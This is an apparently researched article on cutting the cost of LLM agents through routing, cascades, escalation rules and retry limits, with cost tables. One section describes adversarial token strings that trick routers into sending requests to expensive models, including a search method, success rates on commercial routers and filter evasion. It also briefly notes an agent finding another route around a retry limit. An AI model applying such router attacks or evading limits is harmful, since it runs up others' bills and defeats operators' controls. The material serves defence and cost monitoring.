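On a broader measure that covers all budgets, the router beat the best cascade on four of the five benchmarks. On three of those four, its signal was weaker than the cascade's, and it won mainly because it never paid for a cheap attempt on questions that went to a larger model. It did not beat the cascade on TriviaQA, where the wording of a question gave almost no clue to its difficulty and seeing an answer first helped.

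SimpleQA shows the limits of both designs. The cheapest model answered 4.4% of the questions correctly, and the best model, GPT-4o, answered only 38.2%. The cheap model could therefore take over few of the questions, and most calls to the expensive model returned a wrong answer.

On these benchmarks, however, the confidence scores remained useful despite shared difficulty. Across 90% to 100% of the range of scores, depending on the benchmark, the benefit of escalating fell as the cheap model's confidence rose, as a threshold requires. But the benchmarks use single questions that cost a fraction of a cent each, and Bouchard did not test long agent runs. An agent's failed attempts may run longer than its successful ones, which would strengthen the case for a router. Its task may also be hard to judge from the opening request, which would favour a cascade.

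### Routers against simpler choices

Later tests of routers have been less encouraging than RouteLLM's. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten routing methods on 21 datasets and 33 models. Several recent methods, including the commercial router OpenRouter, did not beat the simplest baseline of using the model with the best average accuracy for everything. They did not reliably save money at equal accuracy either.

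The possible gains are still large, because different models get different questions right and a perfect router would do far better than any single model. Existing routers mostly fail to find the right model when only a few can answer. On questions that at most three of 20 small models could answer, two leading routing methods got about 24% right. Li and colleagues suspect that much of routers' current benefit comes from distinguishing broad kinds of work, such as maths and code. If so, a developer could get most of that benefit from a short table that assigns each kind of task to a model.

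As a control, the LiteLLM test kept the mix of models that a rule-based router had chosen but assigned them to the prompts at random. The router, which scores a prompt's complexity from features such as code and words that suggest reasoning, was not significantly better than this shuffled version. It sent 97% of chat prompts to the cheapest model, although that model was good enough for only half of them. A second router, which compares a prompt's meaning with labelled examples, beat the shuffled version by 7.7 points at a similar cost.

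Even so, the better router had a strong competitor in the cheap model alone:

| Strategy | Cost of 300 prompts | Win rate against flagship | Correct out of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship for everything | $9.32 | 50.0% | 82 |
| Router using meaning | $3.89 | 46.8% | 82 |
| Cheap model for everything | $0.25 | 43.7% | 81 |
| Rule-based router | $3.89 | 41.5% | 71 |
| Shuffled control | $3.78 | 39.2% | 68 |

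The semantic router cost 58% less than the flagship but about 16 times as much as the cheap model alone, for one more correct answer and a difference in win rate that could be due to chance. The rule-based router did worse than the cheap model because it sent most prompts to the middle model, which was more expensive and less accurate. This was one small test on one family of models, and LiteLLM makes both routers. The method is still worth copying, which means running every candidate model on the same sample of real tasks, then comparing the proposed design with each model alone and with a shuffled control.

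### When the workload changes

A threshold that gives a 20% escalation rate during testing can give a very different rate later. In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) found an extreme example while preparing another experiment. They set the thresholds of four routers so that about half of the requests from Chatbot Arena would go to the strong model. With the same thresholds, about 98% of exam and maths questions went there. In the running example, a router whose escalation rate rose from 50% to 98% would cost $24.16 a task instead of $13.53. A cascade with a 98% escalation rate would cost $26.57, more than using the expensive model for everything.

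Users are unlikely to report this kind of drift, since their answers stay the same or improve. The bill rises, but a growing business expects that. The escalation rate is a much clearer measure, and developers should record it separately for each kind of task, because a jump in one kind can be hidden in the total. Small samples are noisy. At a true rate of 20%, the rate measured over 100 tasks will typically be off by about four points, and over 1,000 tasks by a little more than one. At 1,000 tasks a week, a rise from 20% to 25% would therefore be visible within a week.

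*Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets* (2026) distinguishes two possible causes of a higher rate. The requests may have changed, or a model may have changed, for example because the provider updated it. To tell these apart, a developer can regularly rerun a fixed set of tasks. If the rate on the fixed set stays at 20% while the live rate climbs, the requests have changed. If both climb, the cause is probably a model or the check.

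How much accuracy a router loses on new kinds of questions depends on how much they differ from its training data. *LLM Router* (2026) describes a router that uses the internal signals a model produces while reading a prompt. After training on science and engineering questions, it lost only 0.74 points of accuracy on humanities and social science. Leaving Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, out of the training data lowered accuracy by 11.43 points.

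Drift can also lower the escalation rate, and with it the bill, if the cheap model is confidently wrong about a new kind of task. Only an audit will reveal this. In an audit, the expensive model also does a random sample of the tasks that did not escalate, and somebody compares the results. *Drift-Aware LLM Routing* proposes testing audit rates from 1% to 30%. In the running example, at a 20% escalation rate, auditing 1% of the tasks that stayed on the cheap tier adds about 20 cents to the average cost of $7.38. Auditing 30% of them adds $5.90, which uses up about a third of the saving.

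### Inputs written to reach the expensive model

A router classifies text, so a person who controls some of that text can try to fool it. An attacker may want to run up somebody else's bill, or to get the best model at the price of a cheap one. Shafran and colleagues showed that both are possible. Putting a short string of odd tokens at the start of the request worked, while adding an instruction to treat the request as complex did not work well. To find a string, they started with a row of exclamation marks, repeatedly picked a position at random, tried 32 replacement tokens there, and kept whichever raised the router's score most. This took 6 to 31 minutes, depending on the router, and the same string then worked on almost any request.

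When the researchers could run the target router themselves, these strings sent the strong model 73% to 100% of the requests that would have gone to the weak one. The attack also worked on some commercial routers whose inner workings the researchers couldn't see. On Unify, the cost of 72 questions rose by a factor of 1.7, from $0.13 to about $0.22. On OpenRouter, some strings had no effect, but others sent every question to GPT-4o and raised the cost more than eightfold, from $0.03 to $0.25. The attack had less effect on NotDiamond, partly because that router already sent 82% of ordinary questions to the strong model.

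Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, repeated such attacks on the four RouteLLM routers. On maths questions, an attacker who could see the router's scores raised the strong model's share from 50% to between 93% and 99.6%. Readable phrases, supposedly written with no knowledge of the router, raised it to between 70% and 95%. However, the researchers had used the same four routers to select the examples on which the phrases were based, which weakens this second result.

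Both groups used routers and models from 2024 or earlier, so the exact rates may not apply to current products, though the weakness probably does. It may matter more for agents than for chatbots, because an agent also reads web pages, emails and files written by strangers. If the router sees that text, those strangers can influence which model the agent uses. An attack on a cascade would instead have to make the check reject good answers or give the cheap model work it can't do. The people on DN42 attempted something similar when they tried to mislead the scanning agent and exhaust its context.

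Filters offer only partial protection. Shafran and colleagues first tried rejecting text that a language model scored as unnatural. On one router, this caught 97% of the altered requests and wrongly flagged 3% of the normal ones. They then searched for strings that also scored as natural, and the same filter caught none of the requests altered with them. Zhang and colleagues trained a filter on examples of the known attacks and report that it detects over 99% of them, with false alarms on fewer than 2.5% of normal requests. An attacker who designs new strings against this filter might get more requests past it, as Shafran and colleagues did with the first filter.

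The most practical measurement is the escalation rate for each user and each source of text. Shafran and colleagues suggest looking for users whose requests reach the strong model unusually often. Ordinary drift tends to affect many users at once, whereas an attack should show up in a few accounts or documents. A developer can check for an attack by running the router again without the outside text. If it switches to the cheap model on task after task, the text is the likely cause.

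Drift or an attack can add only a limited amount to the cost of a single pass. If every task escalates, the running example's cascade costs $27.06 a task, 3.7 times the $7.38 its developer planned for. If the failed attempts run to 80 steps, that rises to $32.72. The bill can grow much larger only if the agent keeps working after the switch or starts again.

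## Switching models in the middle of a task

An agent that escalates halfway through a task has less information than a cascade that escalates after a finished answer, because there is no answer to check yet and the difficulty of the work may still be unclear. Son, Yoon and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-Router* that two bug reports can read almost alike even though one requires correcting a typo and the other requires changing several modules. The agent finds out which kind of bug it has by opening files and running tests.

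Early steps also affect later ones, because the model rereads the history on every call. If a cheap model misreads a log at step 5 and notes the wrong cause, an expensive model that takes over at step 30 may treat that note as fact. Paul and Nandy (2026) warn in *AgentRouter* that a subtly wrong result from a cheap model can spoil the work of the stronger model that follows it. The cost of a cheap step therefore includes the cost of repairing any mistakes. *Agentic Routing* (2026), a report from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, lists retries, tool repair and rebuilding the context among the costs that can make a cheap model expensive.

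### What a switch costs

Suppose the cheap model takes the first 30 steps of the running example and then gets stuck. The expensive model could take over with the full history and finish in ten steps. It could take over with a 5,000-token summary that the cheap model writes, or start again from the original request. The table shows the total cost of the run in each case, including the first 30 steps:

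| How the run continues after step 30 | No caching | Caching |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model takes ten more steps | $2.46 | $0.45 |
| Expensive model takes ten steps with a summary | $5.30 | $1.43 |
| Expensive model takes ten steps with the full history | $10.70 | $2.58 |
| Expensive model restarts and takes forty steps | $26.15 | $4.80 |

With caching, step 31 would cost 1.3 cents on the cheap model. On the expensive model it costs $1.03, because that model has to read and store all 80,000 tokens of history for the first time. The same step would have cost 13 cents if the expensive model had been used from the start, so the empty cache adds about 90 cents.

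The summary may leave out something the expensive model then has to look up again, or it may repeat the cheap model's mistake, so it can cost more than it first appears to. A restart avoids both problems but costs the most.

An agent that switches back and forth may pay many times to process the history without a cache. How often depends on whether each model's cached copy survives while the other is working. *From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness* (2026) assumes that it doesn't, so the agent pays the standard price for the whole history at every switch. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *MultiTurnRoute*, instead track how much of the conversation each model has cached, and show that switching to a model with a lower list price can cost more than staying with the current one.

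The bill depends heavily on whether each model's cached copy survives until that model's next call. If the running example alternates between tiers at every step, the forty steps cost $3.10 if both copies survive and $17.00 if neither does. Using the expensive model throughout costs $4.49. If the cache lasts five minutes and each step takes three, a copy survives when the agent calls the same model at every step but expires when it calls that model only at every second step.

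Keeping the current model can also cost more than switching. In *Switchcraft* (2026), a study of routing for tool calls, a policy that kept the current model whenever it seemed good enough cost 7.3% more than choosing a model afresh each time, with similar accuracy. The policy sometimes kept an expensive model when a cheap one would have been good enough, and the cache discount did not make up the difference.

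*TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026) gives a rule for handing a single step to a cheaper model. The cheaper model has to read the whole history at its normal input price, so the swap saves money on input only if that price is below the expensive model's cached price. In the running example, both prices are $1 per million tokens, so the swap saves nothing on input. With real prices, it can raise the input cost. Moving one step from Fable 5.2 to Haiku 4.5 makes reading the history five times as expensive, because Fable's cached input costs $0.20 per million tokens and Haiku's new input costs $1.

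Giving the cheap model only a small part of the work, such as one long tool result to summarise, avoids this problem, since the expensive model keeps its cache. If the summary is very short, this pays off when:

remaining steps > cheap model's input price ÷ expensive model's cached price

That is one step at the illustrative prices and five at the prices of Haiku and Fable 5.2. But when Kumar and Pandey recalculated the cost of 600 recorded coding runs, delegating nearly every tool result saved only 11% to 19%, and cutting the results short saved as much. Delegating only the largest results lost money in two of the four combinations of model and agent software.

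They also found that, if caching is near-perfect, ignoring it overstates the cost of these runs about sevenfold. The published cost figures for SWE-Router, AgentRouter and *MTRouter* (2026), another system that switches models during a task, leave caching out, so their savings on a real bill may be quite different.

### Reading the first steps before choosing

SWE-Router lets the cheap model work for a few steps, then decides once whether to switch to the expensive model. A second small model, trained on the cheap model's past runs, reads those steps and estimates how likely the cheap model is to fix the bug. If the estimate is high enough, the cheap model continues. Otherwise, the expensive model starts again from the original bug report. Son and colleagues chose a restart partly because a strong model that reads a weak model's reasoning tends to repeat the weak model's mistakes.

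This costs very little in the running example. Three cheap steps cost about 7 cents without caching. If a fifth of tasks then escalate, the average is $6.90 a task, plus the cost of the predictor. The average is $6.89 for a router that never tries the cheap model first and $7.38 for a cascade that waits for a complete attempt.

The tests paired cheap models with Gemini 3 Pro, which fixed 70.4% of 500 bugs for $391. GPT-5-mini fixed 55.6% of them for $17. The researchers scored each router on 100 bugs held back from training, based on how many it fixed across all levels of spending. With GPT-5-mini as the cheap model, letting the router read three steps raised the score from 0.55 to 0.69. With DeepSeek V3.2, letting it read two steps raised the score from 0.63 to 0.78.

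In a second test, on artificial bugs from unfamiliar code projects, the GPT-5-mini version did worse after reading steps. It scored 0.63 after reading none and between 0.48 and 0.55 after reading one to four. The paper proves that extra information can never hurt an ideal router, but a trained router can evidently misuse it. Even in the successful test, reading three of GPT-5-mini's steps did not make the predictions better at separating successes from failures. The source of the improvement is therefore unclear, and with 100 bugs, some of it may be luck.

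### Choosing a model at every step

A router can also choose again before each step. To build AgentRouter, Paul and Nandy ran the steps of 6,250 tasks on four tiers of model and labelled each step with the cheapest tier that came within 2% of the best tier's quality. They then trained a small classifier to predict that tier from features such as the kind of step, the reasoning it seems to need and the length of the context. On 2,400 new tasks, AgentRouter cost 71.8% less than using GPT-4o for every step and kept 97.3% of the quality. Only 14.2% of the steps needed the top tier.

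Several conditions made this easier than most agents' work. The tasks had 4 to 12 steps, and the method requires knowing or estimating the sequence of steps in advance, whereas a coding agent usually decides its next step after seeing the last result. AgentRouter also reruns failed steps on the top tier when the final quality is too low, and the experiment used the answer key to measure that quality. A real system would need a judge, which makes mistakes. The saving was smallest for writing code, at 63.8%.

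OpenSquilla, TokenRhythm's agent software, chooses a model before each step, so it can work without a list of steps in advance. Its router estimates how capable a model the step needs and picks the cheapest one that should be good enough. It raises the estimate if a tool has just failed, a check has found a fault or the action would be hard to undo. On PinchBench, a set of everyday agent tasks, routing this way scored 93.1 at 2.0 cents a task, compared with 94.3 at 16.5 cents for Claude Opus 4.8 in the same software. On DRACO's research tasks, it nearly matched Opus (52.3 against 52.4) at 37 cents instead of 66.

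These are billed amounts, so they already include the cost of any cache discounts lost by switching. They are probably the best evidence here that choosing a model at every step can save money. But DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the cheaper models in the DRACO pool, scored 50.3 on its own for 13 cents a task. Whether two more points are worth another 24 cents depends on the work, and a developer would want to know about the single-model option before building a router.

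A simpler design chooses the model by the kind of work the agent is doing rather than its difficulty. *Subtask-Specific Routing*, by Khalil at LiteLLM, divides coding work into exploring, implementing and verifying. The router recognises each phase from the agent's tool calls. A search means exploring, an edit means implementing and a test run means verifying. The router changes phase only after two consecutive calls of the new kind. Sonnet 5 handles the opening steps, DeepSeek V4 Flash explores, Opus 5 implements and Haiku 4.5 verifies.

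The test compared the router with Opus working alone on twelve tasks. On the nine that both solved, the router cost $1.51 and Opus cost $2.82, a saving of 46%. The router took 205 steps and Opus took 112, but most of the router's steps were nearly free.

The router's models cost $3.12 over all twelve tasks. The three tasks left out of the comparison account for $1.61 of that, more than the other nine together. Khalil does not give Opus's cost for those three, so the saving over all twelve could be larger or smaller than 46%. Comparing only the tasks that both setups solved leaves out the runs in which an agent is most likely to waste money.

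Each Opus step in the routed run also cost about 4.7 cents, compared with 2.5 cents when Opus did every step. Some of the increase is expected because the router gave Opus the edits, which take more output. Empty caches may account for some of the rest.

### Letting the cheap model ask for help

The cheap model's confidence can also trigger a switch while it is still working. In *Policy-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Effective Reasoning*, Si, Lee and Bastani (2026) trained a small neural network to decide, after each step of a maths solution, whether to let the model continue or switch to a larger one. The decision is based on the model's confidence, the length of the step and how far along the solution is. The training rewarded low cost, on the condition that the system should almost never fail a problem that the larger model would have solved.

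With GPT-4.1-mini as the larger model, this worked well on MATH500, a set of competition problems. It got 85.0% right at 0.05 cents a problem, while GPT-4.1-mini alone got 84.8% right at 0.13 cents. On the harder OmniMath problems, it cut costs by only 15% and accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.6%, a bigger loss than the 2% the researchers had aimed for. These costs exclude the small model, which the researchers ran themselves, and maths problems involve no tools or files, so the results may not apply to agents.

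The same experiments show that supervision can cost more than it saves. SpecReason, an older method, has the larger model grade every step the small one takes. It cost 1.7 to 3.4 times as much as using GPT-4.1-mini for everything, and was less accurate on all three sets of problems. The larger model has to read everything so far to grade each step. In the running example, having the expensive model read the history after each of the forty steps would cost $24.40 in input without caching, about as much as having it do the task.

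Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works out when a cheap model should hand over. The simplest version matches the earlier rule for when escalation is worth its price, but also credits the cheap steps that a switch saves. The agent should escalate if:

cheap model's chance of success < expensive model's chance − (cost of escalating − cost of the remaining cheap steps) ÷ value of a correct result

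The decision to switch models should ignore money already spent. In the running example after step 30, a correct result is worth $100 and the expensive model would succeed 95% of the time. Ten more steps with the cheap model cost $0.92. If the expensive model can take over for $9.15, the agent should escalate when the cheap model's chance of success is below 87%. If the expensive model has to restart for $24.60, the threshold falls to 71%.

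This version leaves out the option to wait briefly for better evidence. In Shaikh's simulation, it escalated 68% of tasks, while a policy that included that option escalated 40% and got slightly more tasks right.

Shaikh also ran one small real test, on 257 short coding tasks. The cheap model solved 62% and the stronger one 81%. The system estimated the chance of success from the cheap model's token probabilities and stopped that model as soon as the estimate fell too low. This reached 75% accuracy with 30% fewer generated tokens than letting the cheap model finish first. But the token count weighted both models equally and left out the text the stronger model had to read. If the stronger model's tokens cost ten times as much, the tokens saved by stopping early would be a much smaller part of the bill.

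The main weakness of this approach is that the cheap model can be confident but wrong. When Shaikh made 30% of the failing tasks in the simulation look like successes, accuracy fell from 95% to 86%. The escalation rate also fell, from 47% to 37%, because the cheap model seemed confident on those tasks.

A developer could instead ask the model whether to escalate. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested this with eight models on decisions such as loan approvals, where escalating meant handing the decision to a person. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of cases. They also differed greatly in caution. GPT-5-mini was equally likely to act or escalate when its accuracy was about 53%, while for GPT-5-nano that point was 91%. Letting GPT-5-mini reason and telling it that a mistake was four times as bad as escalating raised its share of correct choices from 65%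 to 87%.

The study did not cover escalation to a more expensive model, but the same differences would matter there. Replacing one small model with another could greatly change the escalation rate even if the escalation rule stayed the same.

### How escalation becomes permanent

Most of this research covers only single tasks. In a working system, the choice of model often persists after the task ends, and a temporary problem can leave a job on the expensive tier indefinitely.

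The cloud company ThakiCloud describes such a rule in *Cutting Agent Operating Costs with Routing*. Its scheduled jobs start on Claude Sonnet. After two bad runs in a row, a script moves the job to Opus, which costs nearly five times as much by the company's figures. The script sends a notification but never moves the job back automatically.

A run counts as bad if the program exits with an error or its log contains signs of an authentication failure, an API error or a crash. Switching to Opus can't renew an expired key or end an outage. If a key expires and nobody replaces it for two hours, every hourly job that uses it will have two bad runs, move to Opus, and stay there even after somebody replaces the key.

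A job can end up on Opus even without an outage. If one run in twenty fails at random, for reasons unrelated to the model, two failures in a row occur after 420 runs on average, which is less than 18 days for an hourly job. Without a way to switch back, nearly every such job eventually ends up on Opus.

The rule may also miss failures that a better model could fix. ThakiCloud assigned one job to Opus because Sonnet had been skipping a stage, and a run that skips a stage can finish without any error.

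Statistics on past success can have a similar effect. Bernstein's *Model Routing & Escalation*, the documentation for a program that coordinates coding agents, describes a router that skips the cheaper model for a given role once it has at least five results and a success rate below 80%. A model that succeeds 90% of the time has about an 8% chance of falling below 80% on its first five tasks. If the router then stopped using it, its record could never improve. Bernstein's settings reserve 10% of choices for trying alternatives, so the cheaper model's record can still improve.

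### Expensive models that nobody chose

An agent can also end up on an expensive model by default, without any decision to escalate. In ThakiCloud's setup, a subagent uses the main session's model unless the call that starts it names another. If the main session runs on Opus, a subagent that only searches files also runs on Opus, at 19 times the price of Haiku. ThakiCloud now requires every such call to name a model.

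The company's evidence that this default has cost it money is inconsistent. It mainly blames the default for spending $705 in one day in June 2026, but also reports that all 18 subagents that day ran on Sonnet as intended. Even so, in the running example, one missing setting would raise the cost of a thousand ten-step subagents from $315 to $3,150.

Fallback lists can also switch a task to an expensive model, because a developer may put the most capable model at the end for safety. PulseAugur's *AI agent costs skyrocket as fallback routes unexpectedly use Claude Opus* summarises a case in which a developer configured Haiku, but fallbacks led to Opus, which made up 92% of the bill. The title of the original post mentions three Opus calls among eight successful ones. The 92% figure is plausible, since it would result if each Opus call cost about 19 times as much as each of the other five. But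 the summary is machine-written and the post promotes a cost-tracking tool, so this is weak evidence that the problem is common.

It does show why such a fallback can go unnoticed. The log recorded eight successes and the agent got its answers, so only a record of which model handled each call would have revealed the problem.

In Bernstein, one component escalates from Sonnet to Opus when a task fails, a check rejects the work or the output contains phrases such as "partial implementation". A separate component handles outages by moving down a list of models that starts with Opus, skipping any that are too weak for the task. It keeps its choice for five minutes to prevent constant switching.

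The components share no information, however, and the documentation gives an example of the problem this can cause. Anthropic refuses a request to Sonnet because of a rate limit, so the task goes to OpenAI's Codex. Codex's work fails a check, and the other component escalates the task to Opus. Sonnet never attempted the task, so nobody knows whether the task needed a more expensive model. The escalation also sends the task back to Anthropic, which had just refused it.

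### Rules that a reviewer can check

The first thing to settle is which failures may escalate. A more capable model can help with a mistake in reasoning, but not with a missing password. A reasonable starting point is:

| What went wrong | Response |
|---|---|
| The result fails a test or a check | May escalate |
| The agent repeats itself without progress | May escalate once, then stop |
| Rate limit, timeout or outage | Wait, or use a fallback at the same price or lower |
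| Expired key or missing permission | Stop and tell a person |
| Missing file or unclear request | Ask a person |
| Crash in the job's own code | Stop and tell a person, unless fixing that code is the task |

One move to the expensive tier per run is a sensible default. The limit should apply to the whole run, so that a restart or a new subagent doesn't reset the count. If the expensive model also fails, the agent should report the failure. Bernstein follows part of this rule, since it stops at the top tier and doesn't escalate past the run's budget.

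The program that runs the agent should approve the switch, since models judge their own limits so differently. For larger sums, it should ask a person and show an estimate based on the current context length. Each approval should cover a fixed number of steps, because steps cost more as the history grows. In the running example, ten expensive steps after step 30 cost $9.15 without caching, but forty cost $48.60.

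Within a run, the agent can return to the cheap tier once a check shows that the problem that caused the switch is fixed, or when the approved steps run out. It should then stay there for a while, because at a context of 100,000 tokens, going back from Fable 5.2 to Haiku 4.5 with an empty cache saves money overall only from the third step.

For scheduled jobs, a promotion to the expensive model should expire so that the job tries the cheap model again. Without caching, an hourly job like the running example costs $590 a day on the expensive model and $59 on the cheap one. Trying the cheap model once a day adds at most $2.46. By the break-even calculation for a single pass, the trial is worth making if the cheap model has more than a 10% chance of success, even without counting the later savings if the job stays on the cheap model.

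A reviewer can test most of these rules in an afternoon with a small budget. One test is to revoke a key for two scheduled runs and see whether any job changes model. Two others are to start a subagent without naming a model and to make the cheap model unavailable, checking which model is used in each case. The reviewer can also make a job fail its checks until it escalates, then fix the cause and measure how long the job takes to return to the cheap tier.

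## Limiting retries

An agent limited to one escalation per run can still repeat a failed call on the cheap tier all night. Retry loops were the largest group in Khan's catalogue of incidents. They are easy to build by accident because most programs that call a remote service include some retry logic.

### Which retries can succeed

A second try can succeed only if something has changed since the first. Agents retry in four main situations, and each needs a different change. The limits in the last column are reasonable starting points, not measured optimums:

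| Why the agent tries again | What could make the next try work | When repetition is useless | Starting limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary fault, such as a timeout | The service recovers | Invalid request, missing file, expired key | Three attempts |
| Malformed answer that the program can't read | The model words its answer differently | The instructions or the reading program are wrong | Two attempts |
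| Result fails a check, so the agent replans | Feedback from the check, or a better model | The task is impossible or the check is wrong | Two attempts |
| Two agents ask each other for clarification | Information from outside the conversation | Neither agent has the answer | One question, then ask a person |

Temporary faults are the best understood kind of failure. According to the Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, remote services often fail for only a few requests or for a short time, so resending the same request often works. HTTP error codes help separate these faults from permanent ones. A client error means the request itself is wrong, while a server error may go away.

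Agents often retry permanent faults too. Mittal (2026) writes in *ChromaFlow* that retries waste money when a file is missing or a command fails the same way every time. Mittal's agent answered 29 of 53 test questions correctly, at an estimated cost of $197. A version with more planning and recovery steps answered 27 correctly, at an estimated $232. The two-question difference could be chance, but the extra spending brought no visible gain.

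A timeout is harder to judge, because the first request may have worked. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) describes an agent that asks a service to create something, gets no reply, looks for the result and finds nothing. The request may have failed, may still be running, or may have finished without showing up yet. In the last two cases, a plain retry creates a duplicate. An idempotency key, which is a label sent with the request, prevents this by letting the service recognise a repeat and do the work only once.

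The program should attach this key, since a model may choose the wrong one. When Liu and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Luna a second, invalid key labelled "Candidate recovery key", it reused the valid key in 10 of 40 cases, compared with 39 of 40 when the invalid key was labelled "Alternative key string". Two larger models reused the valid key every time. Amazon's interface for starting machines accepts a key of this kind, and using one might have prevented some of the duplicate machines in the DN42 case.

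Repeating a request can fix a malformed answer because models choose their words partly at random. If the developer has turned that randomness off, the same request will probably produce the same answer. An agent should therefore include the error message in the second request. If the second answer fails in the same way, the fault is probably in the instructions or in the program that reads the answer.

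Replanning after a failed check works best when the check identifies what was wrong. In *SPOQ* (Carbowitz and Kumar, 2026), a system for coordinating coding agents, a Sonnet model reviews the work of Opus models and returns weak work with specific corrections. Reviews before and after the work reduced defects from 0.34 to 0.20 per task, but the experiment did not separate the effect of rework from that of better planning.

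Two agents can ask each other for clarification indefinitely without causing an error. Suppose a research agent asks a planning agent which country a report should cover, and the planning agent asks what the user wanted. Every call succeeds, so a limit on errors never applies. If the user never named a country, the agents can't find the answer by asking each other. The poorly documented $47,000 loop supposedly worked much like this.

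### How layers multiply

An agent usually runs on several layers of software, and each may have its own retry setting. A scheduler starts the run, the agent's loop prompts the model for the next step, a client library sends the request, and a gateway passes it to the provider. If each layer makes up to three attempts, one failing step can lead to 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 calls.

In the running example, the fortieth call costs about 10 cents on the cheap tier and $1 on the expensive one without caching. If the provider charges for all 81 calls, that step costs $8.14 on the cheap tier or $81.41 on the expensive one. The scheduler's two restarts also repeat the first 39 steps, which adds $4.72 on the cheap tier. Providers usually don't charge for requests they refuse, so the total depends on the kind of failure.

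It also matters whether a setting limits retries or total attempts, because three retries allow four attempts. *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of Google's guide to running reliable services, gives an example in which three layers each allow three retries, for a total of 64 attempts. With four such layers, the total would be 256.

The usual remedy is to retry in only one layer. The blog tianpan.co (2026) recommends at most two or three retries per operation across all layers, so if the client library retries, the gateway and the agent's loop should not. Each layer should retry only the failures it is responsible for. The client library is a good place to retry after a temporary fault because it repeats only the failed request, but it can't evaluate a plan, so the agent's loop has to handle failed checks.

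A layer that stops retrying must also signal the layers above it not to retry. Google's services return a special error for this. In an agent, the layer above may be a language model, which may retry despite the error or find another route, as the Codex agent did, so the program should refuse repeated calls after the limit. A developer can find the real limit by replacing the model with a dummy that always fails and counting the calls.

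### Backoff and retry budgets

Engineers of large services use backoff to keep retries from overloading a service that is already failing. With exponential backoff, a program waits one second after the first failure, then two, then four, usually up to a maximum. Jitter adds a random amount to each wait so that many programs don't all retry at the same moment.

Backoff slows a loop but doesn't end it. The Amazon Builders' Library warns that once the waits reach their maximum, programs keep retrying at that rate, and its usual solution is to limit the number of retries as well. With a maximum wait of one minute, an agent makes about 1,440 attempts a day. If each attempt costs as much as the uncached fortieth call, the loop costs about $145 a day on the cheap tier and $1,450 on the expensive one.

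Longer waits reduce the number of attempts but can make each one more expensive, because the provider's cache may expire in the meantime.

Brooker (2022) points out in a blog post that backoff reduces the total work only when each client waits for one request to finish before sending the next, as a single agent does. But if new users or timers keep starting new agents, those agents send requests while the others wait, so backoff only postpones the work.

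In Google's *Handling Overload*, retry budgets limit each request to three attempts and let each client retry only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests. When a service is rejecting most requests, the first limit alone lets traffic grow to nearly three times its normal level, while adding the second keeps it to about 1.1 times. Google also suggests limiting retries across a whole process, for example to 60 a minute. Amazon's version gives each client a store of retries and, when that runs out, allows more only at a fixed rate.

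These budgets protect servers from overload, but most of them would not keep an agent's spending low. A limit of sixty retries a minute allows 86,400 a day, which would cost about $87,000 at the uncached price of the fortieth call on the expensive tier. A 10% budget allows more retries as the number of ordinary requests grows. An agent needs a fixed retry budget for each run that doesn't refill over time.

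The client library also can't count all of an agent's retries. If an agent rewrites a search query thirty times, the library handles thirty new requests that all succeed. The agent's loop has to count these retries, and it should count them across subagents, because agents that share a quota can use it up by retrying. The retries then hit the same limit and no work gets done, as tianpan.co describes.

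### Retries combined with escalation

Retries cost more when each one can also escalate. Suppose each pass is a cascade like the one priced earlier, in which a share e of tasks escalates to the expensive model. Of those, a share f fails there too, and the agent starts again with the cheap model.

Every task has a first pass, a share ef has a second, a share (ef)² has a third, and so on. Adding these up gives:

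expected cost = one-pass cost ÷ (1 − e × f)

With a limit of N passes, it becomes:

expected cost = one-pass cost × (1 − (e × f)^N) ÷ (1 − e × f)

The one-pass cost is $2.46 + e × $24.60, as before. The results for the running example are:

| Escalate (e) | Then fail (f) | One pass | At most two passes | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | $7.38 | $7.82 | $7.85 |
| 90% | 90% | $24.60 | $44.53 | $129 |
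| 100% | 100% | $27.06 | $54.12 | Never ends |

With a limit of two passes, the agent saves only 3 cents on the ordinary workload in the first row, but it gives up on only 0.36% of tasks. In the second row, it saves about $85 per task but gives up on 66% of them. The last row shows an impossible task, where each pass costs $27.06 and none succeeds.

On these assumptions, a limit doesn't reduce the average cost of a solved task. In the second row, each pass costs $24.60 and has a 19% chance of success, so a solved task costs $129 on average whatever the limit. Any pass, including the first, is therefore worth running only if a solution is worth more than about $129. The case for a low limit is stronger in practice, because the formula assumes that passes are independent and cost the same, and usually neither is true.

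### Why later attempts do worse

If passes are independent, a task that has failed ten times is as likely to succeed next time as a new one. In reality, each failure makes it more likely that the task is hard or impossible. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, compared published results for three coding agents with what independent attempts would achieve:

| Agent | Solved on first attempt | Attempts | Expected if independent | Solved in practice |
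|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdent | 76.1% | 3 | 98.6% | 81.2% |
| USEagent | 33.2% | 5 | 86.7% | 49.5% |
| OpenHands | 26.8% | 5 | 79.0% | 44.1% |

For each agent, at least three-quarters of the tasks that failed once also failed every later attempt. Retries helped even less in *Not All Tokens Are Equal* (Fu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), where a small model tried 200 hard arithmetic problems up to five times each. It solved 75% on the first try and failed all five tries on the rest, so the retries doubled the average cost without solving any more problems.

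A few impossible tasks can therefore account for most of the total cost. In the first row of the cost table, 6% of tasks fail on both models, and the formula treats those failures as chance. If those tasks are impossible instead, the average cost per task is $9.00 with a limit of two passes, $21.99 with ten and $44.72 with 24, the number of passes that hourly restarts would allow in a day. Without a limit, the average has no upper bound.

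Retries also cost more if the agent keeps the history of its failed attempts. In the running example, a forty-step attempt on the cheap tier costs $2.46 without caching. A second attempt that starts with the first one's history costs $5.66, and a third costs $8.86.

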